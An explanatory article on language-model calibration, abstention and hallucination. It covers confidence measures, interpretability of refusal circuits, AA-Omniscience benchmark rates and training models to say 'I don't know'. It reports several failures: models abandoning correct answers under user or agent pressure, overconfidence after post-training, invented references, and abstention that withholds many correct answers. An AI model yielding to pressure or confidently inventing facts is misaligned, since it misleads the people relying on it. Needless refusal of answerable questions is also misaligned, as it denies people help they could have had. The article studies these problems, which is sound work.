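A model that has stored the wrong answer to a question, or no answer, can still avoid misleading people by declining to answer. To decline at the right times, it needs some internal sign of how likely it is to be right. This ability differs from telling true statements from false ones. For example, a quiz player may not know which of two kings died first but still know that they are guessing.

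### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers that it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 should be right, and of 100 that it gives with 30 per cent confidence, 30 should be. If only 60 of the first hundred are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often sort a model's $N$ answers into groups by confidence and report the average gap, called the expected calibration error:

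$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If the second hundred are exactly as accurate as they should be, the error over all 200 answers is 0.10.

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. To be useful for that, the model must also give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

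Two common ways to measure a model's confidence are to read the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer and to ask it how sure it is. The results can differ, because the stated figure is itself generated text. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 may then write that it is 95 per cent sure. Token probabilities can also understate confidence, because a model may divide its probability between several wordings of the same answer.

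In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that this probability, called P(True), was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks.

Training a model as an assistant can damage its calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the calibration error of the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. One likely reason is that raters prefer confident answers.

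A model's calibration error can grow without the model losing information about which of its answers are better. If post-training raised every confidence of 0.3 to 0.7 and every 0.6 to 0.9, the model would be badly overconfident, but its better answers would still have the higher numbers, and a simple correction would restore the original values. Tran also cites research in which the right prompt improved the confidence that models state in words, especially for models trained on human feedback.

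### Four measures that disagree

If a model had a single internal estimate of its chance of being right, different measures of its confidence should rise and fall together. Tran tested this by asking open models short factual questions and then sending follow-up messages. Some messages only asked the model to answer again, and others supplied a right or wrong answer. Tran tracked stated confidence, token probability, P(True) and the output of a probe trained to predict whether the model's first answer was correct.

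In Qwen2.5-7B, when the user merely asked again, accuracy stayed flat, but stated confidence fell and token probability often rose. The probe's score rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one, so the probe seems to have detected which answers the model would keep. That pattern did not hold on new questions in four of the other models.

P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, hardly changed unless the user pushed for a wrong answer. When the model dropped a correct answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model was apparently repeating an answer that it would have rated as false a moment later. A model that can tell true from false but doesn't use that ability when answering would produce this result, although the user's challenge may also have made the model doubt any answer in the conversation.

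A model's stated confidence may be closer to a decision than to an estimate. Tran describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models gave an answer and a confidence, and later chose whether to pass the answer on to a user. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, once corrected for calibration, tracked correctness. Miao and Ungar, whom Tran also cites, found that the direction in a model's activations that predicts accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the one behind its stated confidence. A model can therefore have information about its accuracy that has little effect on the confidence it states.

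### A circuit that responds to familiar names

Researchers at Anthropic have traced part of the mechanism by which one model decides whether to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a famous name, and followed how the features affect one another. Their account runs as follows:

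1. A user's question activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. If nothing else happens, the model declines.
2. A name that the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers that Jordan plays basketball.
4. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the "known entity" features, so the model declines.

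The circuit fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous 2012 paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then produced a likely title. The same failure could explain references with the right first author and invented co-authors.

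The researchers also made up a name, Michael Batkin, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport he plays. The model declined to answer. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, it replied that he plays chess, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it did so quite consistently. This shows that the features can cause the model to invent an answer, but not how many of its ordinary errors arise this way. The researchers say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

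*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, reports similar evidence from a different family of models, Google's Gemma 2. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that separate names it recognises from names it doesn't. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about famous people or invent facts about unknown ones. The tool used to find the directions was trained on the base model, yet the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Apparently, the model learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and post-training connected that distinction to refusal.

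### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how well models decline to answer in practice. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong. Models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident.

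If a model gives $i$ incorrect and $p$ partially correct answers and declines $a$ questions, its hallucination rate is

$$\frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The test also reports a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

The rate varied widely between models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort, and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort, although Astra answered more questions correctly than every model except Claude Fable 5.2.

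A model can have a high rate because it knows a lot. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. Its rate is 15 out of the 60 it did not answer correctly, or 25 per cent. If further training teaches it the answers to the 45 questions it declined, and it still makes the same 15 errors, its rate rises to 15 out of 15, or 100 per cent. The remaining questions are also likely to be ones on which the model has stored something false or recognises the subject without having the fact, and it is harder to know when to decline these than questions on a wholly unfamiliar subject.

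The table shows the difference that the denominator makes. Figures marked "about" follow from the published ones.

| Model and effort | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
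| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Whether Fable is preferable to Argon depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable scores much higher than Argon. Argon would score higher if the penalty were more than about three points.

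The name of the measure is also slightly misleading. When a model repeats a false figure it learned from its training text, it isn't guessing, but the test counts the answer as if the model had made it up.

### Is guessing built into the architecture?

Generating text one token at a time does not by itself seem to force a model to guess, because all these models do it and their rates differ widely. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rate at maximum effort fell from 92 to 51 per cent, while the share of correct answers rose by 4 points to 63 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Wrong answers fell from about 38 to 19 per cent of all questions.

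Companies don't publish enough about their models to show whether the difference came from training or design. Comparing one model at two effort settings is more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort. The effort setting normally changes how much a model reasons before it answers, without changing its weights. So the same network can guess more or less often, and here it guessed more when it reasoned more. Perhaps a model that works on a question for longer is more likely to arrive at something that looks like an answer.

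Larger models don't always have lower hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent, far below those of the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 per cent, although it answered only 16 per cent of questions correctly. GPT-5, at high effort, answered 39 per cent correctly but had a rate of 81 per cent.

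A model's rate also depends on the questions. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 15 per cent for Argon. A month later, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so rates from before and after the revision aren't comparable. A program that declined every question would have a perfect rate, and Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

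### Does a confident answer rest on anything?

Asking a question repeatedly is a common way to measure a model's confidence, and it helped to expose invented references. But a model may give the same answer every time because it has memorised one isolated sentence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested for this by asking about related facts. For example, a model that can name the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 might also be able to answer questions about that mathematician's career.

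One study began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent when the questions came with misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong name. A test based on repetition would have rated all 995 answers as equally secure.

Their score for a fact combines how often the model answers the main question correctly, $\hat p_0$, with how often it answers each of $m$ neighbouring questions correctly:

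$$S=\hat p_0\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i^{\,1/m}$$

If a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbouring questions right 90, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, $S$ is about 0.87. If the third figure is 10 per cent instead, $S$ drops to about 0.42, although the main answer is as consistent as before.

Xu and colleagues then calculated this score for 2,000 facts, with about eight neighbours each, and put pressure only on answers that a model had given with perfect consistency. They compared the 35 per cent of facts with the highest scores with the 35 per cent with the lowest. In tests where other agents exerted the pressure, accuracy fell by these amounts:

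| Model | Well-connected facts | Poorly connected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

The reasoning version also declined more often on the poorly connected facts, so some sign of how well it had learned a fact seems to have affected its behaviour. Connections only partly protected answers from changing, though some of the changes may have been reasonable responses to the other agents' agreement. A well-connected answer can also be false, because false beliefs can support one another, as a conspiracy theorist's do.

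The researchers also trained models to keep their answers stable across different contexts, which made newly learned facts about 30 per cent less fragile. If they are right, teaching models facts in richer contexts, as well as teaching them caution, would help reduce misplaced confidence.

### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", but they first have to find out what it doesn't know. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues asked a small Llama 2 chat model a large set of trivia questions, repeating each one several times. They labelled each question "known" or "unknown" according to how often the model was right, and trained it to decline the unknown ones. The trained model declined most of the new questions it couldn't answer, and the answers it did give were more accurate. The training must have drawn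 on information the model already had, because nobody could have taught it which of the new questions it couldn't answer.

As a side effect, the model began declining some questions it could have answered. Further training on preferred and rejected replies reduced this problem.

Even a perfectly calibrated model loses some right answers when it declines to give its low-confidence ones. If the model with 100 answers at 80 per cent confidence and 100 at 30 per cent declines the second group, it avoids 70 errors but also gives up 30 right answers. Only a sharper signal that divides the second group into near-certain errors and near-certain successes would reduce that loss.

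A model that is simply given the option to abstain can withhold many correct answers as well as wrong ones. When Tran allowed Qwen2.5-7B to abstain, it did so on 94 per cent of the questions that it persistently got wrong, but also on 62 per cent of those that it persistently got right. Suppose a model with these rates would normally answer 120 of 200 questions correctly and 80 wrongly. With the option to abstain, it would give about 46 right answers and 5 wrong ones. About 90 per cent of its answers would be correct instead of 60, but it would have withheld more than half of the right ones. The model abstains more often when it is wrong, so it has some signal of its errors, but the signal is weak or the instruction makes poor use of it.

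Declining to answer is more useful if it leads to a search. Tran collected errors that models repeated when asked again, then gave the models one retrieved sentence for each error. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of the errors, while those that didn't corrected at most 12 per cent. But sentences without the answer led models to abandon as many as 70 per cent of their correct answers, so a model that searches when it already has the right answer can end up with a wrong one.
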